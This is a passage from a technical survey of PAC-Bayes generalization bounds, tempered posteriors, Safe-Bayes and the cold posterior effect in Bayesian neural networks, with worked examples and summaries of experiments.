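Clipping changes the loss, so several researchers have tried to control the moment term for unbounded losses. A classifier's log loss is never negative, so R(w) − r(w) can't exceed R(w), and the exponential of λ(R(w) − r(w)) has a finite average for any single network with a finite true risk. The average over the prior may still be infinite, because the prior may give some probability to networks with arbitrarily large true risk.

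*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) uses this one-sidedness. It replaces the range of the loss with M, the largest expected squared loss of any network in the class, which gives a moment contribution of λM/(2n) and a best temperature of √(nM/(2K)). M can be finite when C is infinite, but it is a maximum over all networks. If the class contains a network that is almost always confidently wrong, M is close to C² even after clipping, and the contribution is about four times Hoeffding's. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) points out that central moments, which measure spread around the mean, can be much smaller than raw ones. For example, a loss that always equals 5 has an expected square of 25 and zero variance.

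One can also assume a limit on the cumulant generating function, which is the g(t) in the proof of Hoeffding's lemma. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* proves its optimised bound under this assumption. The simplest case is a sub-Gaussian loss, for which g(t) ≤ s²t²/2 for every network, as if the loss varied like a Gaussian with standard deviation s. The best temperature is then s√(n/(2K)), and the gap is s√(2K/n). With 60,000 images and K = 1,000:

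| s | Best T | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5.76 (= C/2, Hoeffding's worst case) | 31.5 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

The weight from Bayes' rule is the best choice here only if the loss of every network varies by about 0.18 nats from example to example. A network that guesses uniformly has the same loss on every example, while the loss of an untrained network with large weights varies by far more than 0.18 nats.

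Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, let the range depend on the network. If the outputs of network w, before conversion to probabilities, never exceed a length a(w), and the loss changes by at most ℓ per unit of output, then

$$\Psi(\lambda, n) \le \ln \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda^2 \ell^2 a(w)^2}{2n}\right)\right].$$

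For cross-entropy, ℓ is √2. If a linear classifier has inputs of length at most 1 and a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 0.1 on each weight, then a(w) is at most the length of the weight vector, and the average over the prior is finite only if λ < √n/(0.1√2). With 60,000 examples, λ must be below 1,732, so the temperature must be at least 35. In this bound, a Gaussian prior thus limits λ to a multiple of √n.

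Germain and colleagues wanted a guarantee at λ = n, because that gives the Bayesian posterior. They assume that the loss is sub-gamma, a condition that allows heavier tails than a Gaussian. It has a variance factor s² and a scale c, and requires

$$\ln \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{tU}\right] \le \frac{t^2 s^2}{2(1 - ct)} \quad \text{for } 0 < t < \frac{1}{c},$$

where the average is over the data and over networks drawn from the prior. For c < 1, their Corollary 5 gives a moment contribution of s²/(2(1 − c)) at λ = n. Like C²/8, it doesn't shrink as n grows.

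They tested the corollary on linear regression with 20 inputs and between 10 and a million examples. With s² = 0.280 and c = 0.005, the permanent gap was 0.14 nats. The corollary's bound was tighter than the bounds for bounded losses, computed by cropping the loss to between 1 and 4. Of these, the bound with λ = √n converged to the true risk but was useful only above about 100,000 examples. The linear bound at λ = n stayed between 5.8 and 6.4. The loose constant 1/2 contributed 4.5 of that, and the correct constant, 1/8, would have lowered the bound to between 2.4 and 3.0.

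The gap is small partly because the model assumed a noise variance of 2, which flattens the log loss. The true variance was 1/9. The model's posterior is the one that a model with the correct variance would give at T = 18. With the correct variance, the paper's formulas give s² = 4.96, c = 0.09 and a permanent gap of 2.7 nats.

The proof also has a flaw. It multiplies n separate averages, each over its own draw of w from the prior, whereas in the moment term all n examples share a single draw. The average of an nth power is at least as large as the nth power of the average, so the step fails unless the sub-gamma condition holds for each w separately. In the regression experiment, the exact moment term at λ = n is infinite once n exceeds 1/c = 200. There the plotted curve stayed above the true risk, but the theorem doesn't establish it as a bound. Shalaeva and colleagues restate the result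 and require λ itself to be below 1/c.

They also show why the regression bound never converges, even with a different λ. The derivation discards the factor e^{−λr}, which would otherwise cancel most of e^{λR}. Keeping it gives, for squared loss,

$$\Psi(\lambda, n) = \ln \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\!\left[\frac{e^{\lambda v(w)}}{\left(1 + 2\lambda v(w)/n\right)^{n/2}}\right] \le \ln \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\!\left[e^{2\lambda^2 v(w)^2/n}\right],$$

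where v(w) is the true risk of w. If the prior covers only weights with v(w) ≤ V, the moment contribution is at most 2λV²/n, which vanishes at λ = √n. A Gaussian prior gives some probability to every weight vector. The exact expression is then finite only below a limit on λ that doesn't grow with n, so the KL contribution can't vanish.

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, also find that many bounds for unbounded losses contain terms that don't shrink with n, require parameters fixed before the data arrive, or get much worse as δ becomes small. Their own bounds avoid these problems but still assume a known limit on the cumulant generating function, a moment or the variance. For a neural network with a Gaussian prior, nobody has such a limit without clipping the loss or restricting the weights.

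### Constant weights that converge

Despite the floor at λ = n, η = λ/n doesn't have to shrink towards zero if networks close to the best one have losses close to its loss on almost every example. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, measure each network's loss relative to the best network's loss. Their condition limits the variance of this excess loss to a constant L times its mean, the excess risk, and a second constant b limits its tails. As q concentrates near the best network, the mean and the variance shrink together.

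For any constant η below both 2/L and 1/(2b), they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the average excess risk under the Gibbs posterior is at most

$$\frac{2}{(1 - \eta L/2)\,\eta n}\left[\kappa \ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + \ln\frac{2}{\delta} + C_0\right].$$

The number κ comes from singular learning theory, which studies models where many weight settings give the same predictions. The prior probability that a network has excess risk below ε shrinks roughly like ε^κ as ε decreases, with a logarithmic correction described by m, which is at least 1. In a regular model with d weights, κ is d/2, but it can be much smaller in an overparameterised model. For networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, κ is at most half the number of weights in the smallest network that computes the true function, regardless of the size of the trained network.

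The gap now shrinks like ln n/n at a fixed temperature, but the theorem doesn't cover T = 1 in the paper's examples. For the logistic loss, L is 8/(τ(1 − τ)), where τ is a lower limit on the probability of the less likely label. L is therefore at least 32, so the temperature has to exceed 16, or 44 when τ = 0.1. For squared loss with noise variance σ² and predictions of size at most B, L is 32B² + 4σ², so η has to be below 1/(16B² + 2σ²). Bayes' rule gives squared error a weight of 1/(2σ²), which this limit approaches only as B goes to zero.

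Wang and Yang verify the condition for the logistic loss only near the best classifier, while the theorem assumes it for every network. The constant C₀ doesn't depend on n, but it can be very large. In their application to filling in a matrix from a few noisy entries, for example, κ is 1,090 for a matrix with 1,000 rows, 20 columns and rank 2, modelled as a product of two matrices with an inner dimension of 10. Half the number of weights is 5,100. With 10,000 observations, κ ln n is about 10,000, and the order they give for the constant is about a hundred times larger.

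For log loss with a correctly specified model, bounds on the Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence, hold for every η below one without a moment condition.

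## The view that the data should count for less

The Rényi bounds need no moment condition because they compare each network with the true distribution instead of limiting its loss. They fail at η = 1, the value Bayes' rule requires, which is one argument for giving the data less weight. Another is that when the model is misspecified, the posterior at η = 1 can favour poor predictors however large the dataset.

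### A bound without a moment term

Suppose first that the model is correctly specified, with true distribution p₀. Write p_w for the distribution that network w represents. For η between 0 and 1, the following identity defines the Rényi divergence of order η between the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{p_w(x)}{p_0(x)}\right)^{\eta}\right] = \int p_w(x)^{\eta}\,p_0(x)^{1-\eta}\,dx = e^{-(1-\eta)\,D_\eta(w)}.$$

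For example, if a photograph's label is "cat" with probability 0.8 and the network gives that label probability 0.5, then at η = 1/2 the average on the left is 0.949 and D is 0.105. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

Let r₀ be the average log loss of the true distribution on the training examples. Nobody knows r₀, but it doesn't depend on q. The bound follows from the same steps as the general PAC-Bayes theorem.

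1. For n independent examples, the product of the ratios raised to the power η is exp(ηn(r₀ − r(w))), and its mean over datasets is exp(−(1 − η)nD_η(w)).
2. Set h(w) = ηn(r₀ − r(w)) + (1 − η)nD_η(w). The mean of e^h over datasets is then exactly 1 for every w, and so is its mean over datasets and the prior together.
3. Apply the change-of-measure inequality to h, then Markov's inequality, and rearrange.

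With probability at least 1 − δ, for every q at once,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[D_\eta(w)] \le \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\left[\mathbb{E}_q[r(w)] - r_0 + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\eta n}\right].$$

The bracketed terms that depend on q are the shared objective with λ = ηn, so the tempered posterior at T = 1/η minimises the right side over all distributions. Tempered variational inference minimises it over the family it searches.

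Several authors contributed to this result. *Semiparametric inference using fractional posteriors* (2023) credits Walker and Hjort with proving consistency in 2001 and Zhang with the rates of convergence. Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang (2016), in *Bayesian fractional posteriors*, proved the high-probability version for the tempered posterior itself, which they call the fractional posterior. Alquier and Ridgway (2017), in *Concentration of tempered posteriors and of their variational approximations*, extended it to every q, which is needed for variational approximations.

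In the one-weight example, with ten measurements and a prior variance of 1, the moment term in the general bound is infinite at η = 1/2, because it is finite there only when the prior variance is below 0.6. The Rényi bound is finite at this η. Alquier and Ridgway also give a version for the average over datasets, which has no δ and replaces the excess training risk with the excess true risk. If the true mean is 1, this version gives the following values.

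| η | Bound on the average D_η | Actual average D_η |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.066 |
| 0.9 | 1.60 | 0.086 |
| 0.99 | 16.5 | 0.090 |

The factor 1/(1 − η) makes the bound grow without limit as η approaches one, but the actual divergence hardly changes. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that, for a fixed dataset, the tempered posterior converges to the ordinary one as η rises to one. The ordinary posterior is also more accurate in this example. The average squared distance between a weight drawn from q and the true mean is 0.18 at η = 1 and 0.26 at η = 1/2.

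Like Zhang's inequality at λ = n, the bound applies to a weaker quantity than log loss, one that rare, confident mistakes barely affect. This is partly why the bound holds even though log loss is unbounded.

### What tempered variational inference inherits

For a restricted family, the right side of the bound is small only if the family contains a suitable distribution. Alquier and Ridgway make this precise. If some member of the family has an average excess true risk of at most ε and a KL penalty of at most nε, then the average Rényi divergence of the variational solution, over datasets, is at most

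$$\frac{1+\eta}{1-\eta}\,\varepsilon,$$

which is 3ε at η = 1/2 and 19ε at η = 0.9. In effect, the family must include distributions concentrated near the true weights that are not too far from the prior. Using this condition, they prove that a mean-field approximation with Gaussian priors recovers a low-rank matrix from noisy entries at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors.

*α-Variational Inference with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang, Pati and Bhattacharya, 2017) extends the theory to models with hidden variables, such as mixtures where the component that produced each example is unobserved. The objective then has an extra non-negative term that measures how much the approximation over the hidden variables loosens the likelihood. The paper's bound still holds for every η below one.

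These guarantees concern where q concentrates, not its shape. Yang and colleagues point out that variational approximations typically have covariances that are too small, and that q can approach the true weights at the optimal rate while its shape remains far from the posterior's. Such a bound therefore doesn't ensure that the uncertainty estimates of a Bayesian neural network are reliable.

### Why the guarantee stops at η = 1

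At η = 1, the average ratio of model probability to true probability is 1 for every network. In the photograph example, it is 0.8 × (0.5/0.8) + 0.2 × (0.5/0.2) = 1. The term (1 − η)nD_η(w) vanishes, and what remains of the inequality is

$$0 \le \mathbb{E}_q[r(w)] - r_0 + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

This is true but contains nothing about how far q is from the truth.

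An example of Zhang's shows that a better proof can't restore the guarantee without further assumptions. There are 2m possible outcomes, with m much larger than n, and the true distribution is uniform over them. The prior gives the true distribution probability 1/4 and divides the other 3/4 equally among 2ⁿ rivals. Each rival is uniform on a randomly chosen half of the outcomes and gives the rest probability zero.

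One observation outside a rival's half eliminates it, so each rival survives n observations with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 2ⁿ rivals, one survives on average, and at least one survives in about 63% of datasets. A survivor spreads its probability over half as many outcomes as the truth does, so its likelihood is 2ⁿ times as high. This more than offsets its tiny prior probability, and Bayes' rule gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of each survivor over the truth. The survivor's true risk is infinite because it assigns probability zero to half of all future observations.

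With n observations, tempering multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 2^((1−η)n). At η = 0.9 and n = 100, the truth is 341 times as probable as a survivor. With 10,000 observations, η = 0.999 gives the same odds.

The rivals here change with the sample size, but the failure also occurs with a fixed prior, in an older counterexample that Bhattacharya and colleagues describe. The posterior at η = 1 concentrates on distributions exactly as far from the truth as those that survive in Zhang's example, even though the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. In the same example, the tempered posterior converges to the truth at the rate n^(−1/3)/(1 − η).

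Some guarantees still hold at η = 1. Zhang proves that the posterior's average probability for any event chosen in advance converges to the true probability if the prior gives enough weight to distributions near the truth. In the example with the rivals, the average error in such a probability is at most 1.5 percentage points at n = 10,000. This is consistent with the failure, because the half of the outcomes that a survivor excludes depends on the data, so it can't be chosen in advance.

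For stronger results, Yang and colleagues need statistical tests that separate the truth from distant distributions with exponentially small error rates. The tests must work on a part of the parameter space that holds nearly all the prior probability. Such tests always exist for a compact parameter space under the Hellinger distance, which is related to the Rényi divergence. A correctly specified network whose weights lie in a bounded box would therefore converge at η = 1 too, although the theorem could require an impractically large sample.

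The theory for correct models gives little reason to temper heavily, because a weight of 0.999 satisfies its conditions as well as 0.5 does. Alquier and Ridgway state that their results do not help choose η and call the choice an important open issue.

### Misspecified models need a larger gap

In a misspecified model, the natural target is w*, the setting with the lowest true risk. The same proof works with the true distribution in the denominator replaced by that of w*, provided that for every w

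$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{p_w(x)}{p_{w^*}(x)}\right)^{\eta}\right] \le 1.$$

If the model is correct, this average is 1 at η = 1 and less than 1 for smaller η. If the model is wrong, the average can exceed 1 even when η is well below 1, and the proof then no longer shows that q approaches w*.

Suppose the model assumes a noise variance of 1, but the true variance is 2. For a weight at distance d from the true mean, the average ratio is exp(ηd²(2η − 1)/2), which is at most 1 only if η ≤ 1/2. The assumed variance makes each measurement count as twice as informative as it is, and halving the data weight corrects this.

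Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that the condition holds for every η below 1 if the set of model distributions is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Their preprint makes the same claim whenever w* lies in the interior of the parameter space, but the Gaussian example contradicts it, because w* is an interior point there and the average still exceeds 1 for η above 1/2. Gaussians with different means and the same variance do not form a convex set, because a mixture of two of them is not Gaussian.

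Alquier and Ridgway give a bound that needs no such condition, but it never falls below η/(1 − η) times the excess true risk of the best network. This minimum equals the excess at η = 1/2 and is nine times as large at η = 0.9.

An orthodox Bayesian can easily answer the Gaussian example by estimating the noise variance instead of assuming it. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) studies a case where this fails.

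### The regression simulations and Safe-Bayes

Grünwald and van Ommen used ordinary linear regression, with Gaussian noise of the same unknown variance at every input and a prior over models of increasing dimension. They tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they drew the point from a linear model that the prior covered, and on tails, they set its input and response to exactly zero. The data therefore had no outliers. The model contained the true regression function, and its only wrong assumption was that the noise was equal at every input.

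One example had 100 points, about half of them at the origin, and used polynomials of degree up to 50 as candidates. The ordinary posterior overfitted and predicted badly. It did well without the points at the origin, even though those points fit the true function perfectly. As the sample grew, the ordinary posterior moved to higher-dimensional models that predicted worse.

Harmless points can cause this by increasing the gain in log-likelihood from overfitting. When the noise variance is fitted to the data, the highest log-likelihood of a regression with n points is −(n/2) ln S plus a constant, where S is the sum of squared residuals. Any curve through the origin fits the 50 points there exactly, so only the other 50 contribute to S, but n is still 100. If extra polynomial terms halve S by fitting noise, the log-likelihood rises by 34.7. With the 50 informative points alone, it would rise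 by 17.3. The harmless points therefore double the gain, and η = 1/2 would undo the doubling.

Grünwald and van Ommen's procedure, Safe-Bayes, chooses η by sequential prediction, so it does not require knowing this value in advance. It develops Grünwald's earlier proposal in *The Safe Bayesian*.

1. Fix a grid of values of η, with 1 as the largest.
2. For each η, go through the examples in order. Before each one, compute the tempered posterior from the preceding examples only.
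3. Record the average loss of that posterior on the next example.
4. Add up these losses and choose the η with the lowest total.

In the cat example, the loss on the first photograph is 0.308 at every η because only the prior is available. After that photograph, the posterior at η = 1 gives network A a probability of 0.6, and the loss on the second photograph is 0.615. At η = 1/2, the probability is 0.55 and the loss is 0.664. The total loss is 0.924 at η = 1 and 0.972 at η = 1/2, so Safe-Bayes would choose η = 1 from these two values.

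If step 3 used the loss of the averaged prediction instead of the average loss, the total at η = 1 would be the negative log evidence, which is 0.799 here. In a misspecified model, an average over many poor regression functions can predict well because the mixture lies outside the model. The evidence is then high even though every function the posterior favours is poor, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. The average loss is also high then, so Safe-Bayes moves to a smaller η. In the polynomial example, it chose about 0.4 and predicted well.

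The procedure takes a lot of computation because it requires a new posterior for every example and every η. Alquier and Ridgway also doubt whether this kind of adaptive tuning carries over to variational approximations.

A smaller η doesn't fix every kind of misspecification. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (Khribch and Alquier, 2026) uses an example due to Lucien Birgé in which the model is a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to θ. Of 100 observations, on average about 98 fall below 0.1 and two fall between 0.1 and 0.9. The value θ = 0.1 describes the data source very well, but a single observation at 0.6 gives every θ below 0.6 a likelihood of zero. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so tempering cannot restore those values.

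### Noisy labels and the shortest message

Classification gives a stronger reason to reduce the data weight, because in the worst case no fixed value of η is small enough. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford (2004) built data sources for which both Bayesian prediction and minimum description length (MDL) stay worse than the best available classifier at every large sample size. MDL chooses the classifier that gives the shortest message for the classifier and the labels together, as in the argument of Hinton and van Camp. If the best classifier has an error rate of 10%, the error rate of these methods can approach 23.4%, which is half the binary entropy of 10%.

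Zhu and colleagues sharpen this result and extend it from lists of classifiers to distributions over them. Their data term uses the binary entropy of the training error rather than a plain log loss, so their results do not necessarily apply to a network trained with the ELBO.

In the construction, every classifier uses one coordinate of the input, and each coordinate is a noisy copy of the label. One coordinate is wrong 10% of the time and has a sizeable prior probability. Infinitely many others are each wrong 25% of the time, with independent mistakes, and their prior probability decreases slowly along the list.

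With 1,000 examples, describing the mistakes of the good classifier takes 469 bits, and naming it takes about 3 more. A bad classifier gets all 1,000 labels right with probability 0.75¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 2⁴¹⁵. The list is infinite, so such a classifier will turn up, and naming it takes about 430 bits. It makes no training errors, so there is nothing else to describe. The message is about 40 bits shorter, and the rule chooses a classifier with an error rate of 25%. The two costs per example are equal at an error rate of

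$$1 - 2^{-H(0.1)} = 27.8\%.$$

This is the upper bound given earlier for T = 1, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the error can come arbitrarily close to it. A colder temperature raises the limit, which is 47.8% at T = 1/2 and would exceed 50% if the competitor's error rate were above 11%.

The model is misspecified because it assumes that the good classifier's mistakes are random flips that cannot be predicted from the input. A majority vote over the other coordinates would identify almost all of them, but no single classifier in the list can represent that vote.

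### The Bayesian reading of this rule

At T = 1 the rule is a form of empirical Bayes, so the failure cannot be attributed to the entropy objective alone. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for the label-flipping model described earlier, with flip rate ε, their rule gives the same distribution as choosing the ε with the highest marginal likelihood and then applying Bayes' rule to the classifiers.

Other values of T also have a Bayesian reading, but an awkward one. They correspond to choosing ε after multiplying the marginal likelihood by a prior proportional to

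$$\left[(1-\varepsilon)^{T} + \varepsilon^{T}\right]^{-n/T}.$$

At T = 2, this prior favours a flip rate of one half over a flip rate of zero by a factor of 2⁵⁰ when n = 100 and 2⁵⁰⁰ when n = 1,000. No one's beliefs about label noise depend on the number of labels in this way. With any prior on ε that stays the same as n grows, the rule behaves in the limit as it does at T = 1, so on this analysis a Bayesian cannot avoid the worst case by choosing such a prior more carefully.

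A full Bayesian would average over ε instead of choosing one value. Zhu and colleagues show that the bad constructions also make this posterior fail, so its limiting error can approach 27.8% when a competitor has 10% error. They do not rule out a larger error, because upper bounds for the full posterior are an open question. It is also unknown whether a growing T restores consistency.

For their own rule, consistency returns if T grows without limit but more slowly than n/log n. The best choice, up to constants, is

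$$T = \sqrt{\frac{n}{\mathrm{KL}(q^* \parallel p) + \log_2 n}},$$

where q* is the competitor. This is the same √n growth that the general bounds recommend for a bounded loss. With 10,000 examples and a competitor whose KL penalty is 10 bits, T is about 21. The excess error then shrinks roughly like 1/√n. A temperature that grows faster than n keeps the posterior close to the prior and prevents learning.

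### How far the worst cases reach

Each of these constructions depends on a special structure. Zhang's example needs exponentially many competing hypotheses, each with just enough prior probability to offset its small chance of remaining consistent with the data. The classification example needs infinitely many classifiers with independent mistakes, and a prior that doesn't penalise the later ones too heavily. Grünwald and van Ommen's data contain many points with no noise.

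None of them involves a neural network. A network has weight settings that fit noisy labels, but the results depend on how much prior probability those settings have compared with the good ones. Nobody has calculated this for a Gaussian prior over the weights of a large network. The harm also depends on the amount of label noise. At T = 1, the worst case is 5.4% if the competitor has 1% error and zero if it makes no errors.

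The results show that η = 1 does not protect against misspecification in general, and that a warmer posterior sometimes does. If neural networks resembled the bad cases, their predictions on new data should improve as T rises above one, which experiments can test.

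## The view that the data should count for more: cold posteriors in neural networks

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled weights from the posteriors of two neural networks at a range of temperatures and got the best predictions far below T = 1. They named this the cold posterior effect. It conflicts with the standard KL weight of one and with the warm temperatures (T > 1) supported by most PAC-Bayes bounds and the theory of misspecified models.

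### Two networks at many temperatures

The first network was a ResNet-20, a convolutional network with 20 layers. It classified CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The second combined convolutional and recurrent layers and classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 20,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. Both had a standard Gaussian prior on every weight.

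Wenzel and colleagues sampled with Langevin dynamics. Write U(w) for the negative logarithm of likelihood times prior, m for a momentum, h for the step size, γ for a friction constant and ε for fresh Gaussian noise. Leaving out a rescaling of the weights, one step is

$$m \leftarrow (1-h\gamma)\,m - h\,\nabla U(w) + \sqrt{2\gamma h T}\;\varepsilon, \qquad w \leftarrow w + h\,m.$$

The temperature affects only the size of the noise. At T = 0 the method is ordinary gradient descent with momentum. At T = 1, with small enough steps, the weights spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. U includes the prior, so lowering T cools the whole posterior instead of tempering only the likelihood. For the ResNet, Wenzel and colleagues made 1,500 passes through the data, saved 27 networks, and averaged their predicted probabilities.

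At T = 1, the averaged ResNet classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, with a log loss of 0.358. A single network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reached 92.2%. The average's accuracy and log loss both improved when T was below about 1/10, and it still beat the single network at T = 10⁻⁴, where each photograph counts ten thousand times in the posterior. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave an accuracy of 82.0% and a log loss of 0.425, and the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

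Cold temperatures were already common. Wenzel and colleagues listed four earlier papers that sampled at T = 1/5 or below, one of them because of a programming mistake. Papers on variational inference had multiplied the KL penalty by factors from 10⁻⁵ to 1/2. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

They first tested whether errors in their sampler caused the effect. In an accurate simulation, the average squared momentum of each group of weights should be close to T. For the ResNet, 2 of 132 groups fell outside a range that should contain 99% of them, about as many as chance predicts. They also tested small networks on data generated from the model and its prior, where T = 1 must be best on average. On these networks, their sampler agreed with an unbiased one, and both did best at T = 1. Neither changing the minibatch size nor extrapolating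 to an infinite number of saved networks removed the effect on the large networks. The extrapolation lowered the ResNet's log loss at T = 1 only to 0.341.

### Sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that needs far more computation. It draws each sample in three steps.

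1. Give the weights a random momentum.
2. Follow the resulting path over the surface U in many tiny steps, computing the gradient on the whole training set each time.
3. Move to the end of the path or stay at the start, with a probability that corrects for the numerical error of the path.

On CIFAR-10, one sample took 70,248 gradient steps, and the three runs together took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. Izmailov and colleagues used 40,960 of the training images and replaced batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using the other images in the minibatch, with a method that treats each image separately.

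At T = 1, the averaged prediction was right on 89.6% of test images. An ensemble of 50 separately trained networks reached 88.5%, mean-field variational inference 86.5% and a single SGD network 83.4%. The comparison put the single network at a disadvantage because none of the methods used data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), which helps SGD a great deal. Wenzel and colleagues trained their SGD network with augmentation on the full training set.

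Izmailov and colleagues ran this sampler at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10 on the film reviews, but only at T = 1 on CIFAR-10. On the reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss. The probabilities matched the observed frequencies slightly better at colder temperatures, and the warm temperatures of 3 and 10 did not help. They also reran Wenzel and colleagues' code for the reviews with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with 81% in the earlier paper's plot.

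The effect on CIFAR-10 did reappear when they ran that code. They then switched augmentation and batch normalisation on and off separately.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| per image | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
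| per image | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling helped when they used data augmentation and hurt when they did not, whichever normalisation they chose. They concluded that the effect was largely an artefact of augmentation. But their best accuracy and log loss came from combining augmentation with a cold temperature, so someone who only wants a good classifier would still cool the posterior.

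Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test, without augmentation or batch normalisation, and called it slightly inconclusive. Accuracy was 87.8% at T = 0.019 and 87.1% at T = 1, and the log losses were nearly equal. Their accuracy at T = 1 was almost three points above the corresponding entry in the table, so details of the sampling change accuracy by more than the 0.7 points between the two temperatures.

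The advantage of T = 1 also depends on the test data resembling the training data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Hamiltonian samples averaged 70.9% accuracy, about the same as a single SGD network and six points below the ensemble. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits with added noise, lowering the temperature to 10⁻³ closed the gap to SGD.

### Curated labels

Aitchison proposed that the usual likelihood is wrong because of how people build image datasets. Several annotators label each picture, and the builders keep it only if they all agree. Suppose the network's probabilities describe how one annotator would label picture x, and S annotators answer independently. The probability that all of them choose label y is then

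$$p(y \mid x, w)^S,$$

which is the tempered likelihood at T = 1/S.

This also explains why tempered class probabilities do not add up to 1. In the earlier example, the squares of 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 0.82, and the missing 0.18 is the probability that two annotators disagree and the builders discard the picture. The cold likelihood is therefore part of a proper probability model. The full model also has a factor for the discarded pictures, which favours networks whose predictions for them are uncertain. A plain tempered posterior omits this factor.

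Extra labels strengthen the likelihood relative to the prior. If curation explains the effect, even the most probable weight setting should predict better when the likelihood is cold, and Aitchison reported that it does. But a temperature of 1/10 would require ten annotators per picture who all agreed, and one of 10⁻⁴ would require ten thousand. According to Pitas and Arbel, curation accounts for only part of the effect in Aitchison's results.

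### Augmented images and the number of examples

With augmentation, a network is trained on a different random crop or mirror image of each photograph on every pass, but the posterior is still computed as if there were n examples. It isn't obvious what one photograph should contribute to the likelihood. For example, a photograph might have two versions, and a network choosing between two labels might give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one version and 0.4 on the other.

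- Ordinary training averages the two log losses, 0.105 and 0.916, which gives 0.511. This equals the loss of a single probability of 0.6. The same calculation gives the wrong label 0.245, so the two "probabilities" add up to 0.845 and are not a likelihood.
- Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.65 for the correct label and 0.35 for the other. This is a proper likelihood, with a loss of 0.431.
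- Treating the versions as two separate examples gives a loss of 1.022, which is twice the ordinary training loss and so corresponds to T = 1/2.

With ten versions per photograph, the last option corresponds to T = 1/10. Some earlier researchers justified cold temperatures by counting each image five or ten times. Izmailov and colleagues also thought it reasonable to lower the temperature with augmentation, because the model observes more data. But ten crops of one photograph carry less information than ten photographs, so the right multiple must be less than the number of versions. Wenzel and colleagues argued against adjusting n at all. They showed that the ordinary training loss with augmentation corresponds to an exact posterior under a modified prior.

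If miscounting fully explained the cold posterior effect, a proper likelihood for augmented data would remove it. Nabarro and colleagues constructed such a likelihood in *Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks and the Cold Posterior Effect* (2022), and Cheng and colleagues report that the effect persisted.

### The prior

Wenzel and colleagues also doubted the standard Gaussian prior. When they drew ResNet weights from it, a typical draw assigned nearly all the training images to the same few classes, which is implausible behavior to expect from an image classifier. Even when they changed the prior's variance, the best temperature stayed well below one at every value they tried. Larger networks needed lower temperatures.

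Cooling keeps the posterior's peak in place, so it can only help here by reducing the spread around it. If a poor prior gives a lot of probability to mediocre networks, the posterior at T = 1 can still do the same, and cooling lowers that probability.

Fortuin and colleagues tried other priors in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2022). Heavy-tailed priors, which allow a few very large weights, improved predictions and reduced the cold posterior effect in some networks, but in larger networks a better-matched prior could make the effect stronger. Izmailov and colleagues, using a more precise sampler, found that the prior made little difference. Their sampler beat SGD at every prior variance they tried, and on the film reviews three families of prior gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%.

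Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, reproduced the cold posterior effect with each of curation, augmentation and a poor prior on its own, so removing one suspected cause may not remove the effect.

### Underfitting

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) gives a condition that covers all of these causes: a cold posterior effect implies that the posterior at T = 1 underfits. For a tempered posterior, part of the reason is a short calculation. Differentiating the average training risk with respect to the data weight η gives

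$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\eta}[r(w)] = -n\,\mathrm{Var}_{q_\eta}[r(w)],$$

which is never positive. In the cat example, the average training risk is 0.303 at η = 1 and 0.205 at η = 2. If a colder posterior also predicts new data better, then it is better on both the training data and the new data, and the posterior at T = 1 has fitted too loosely.

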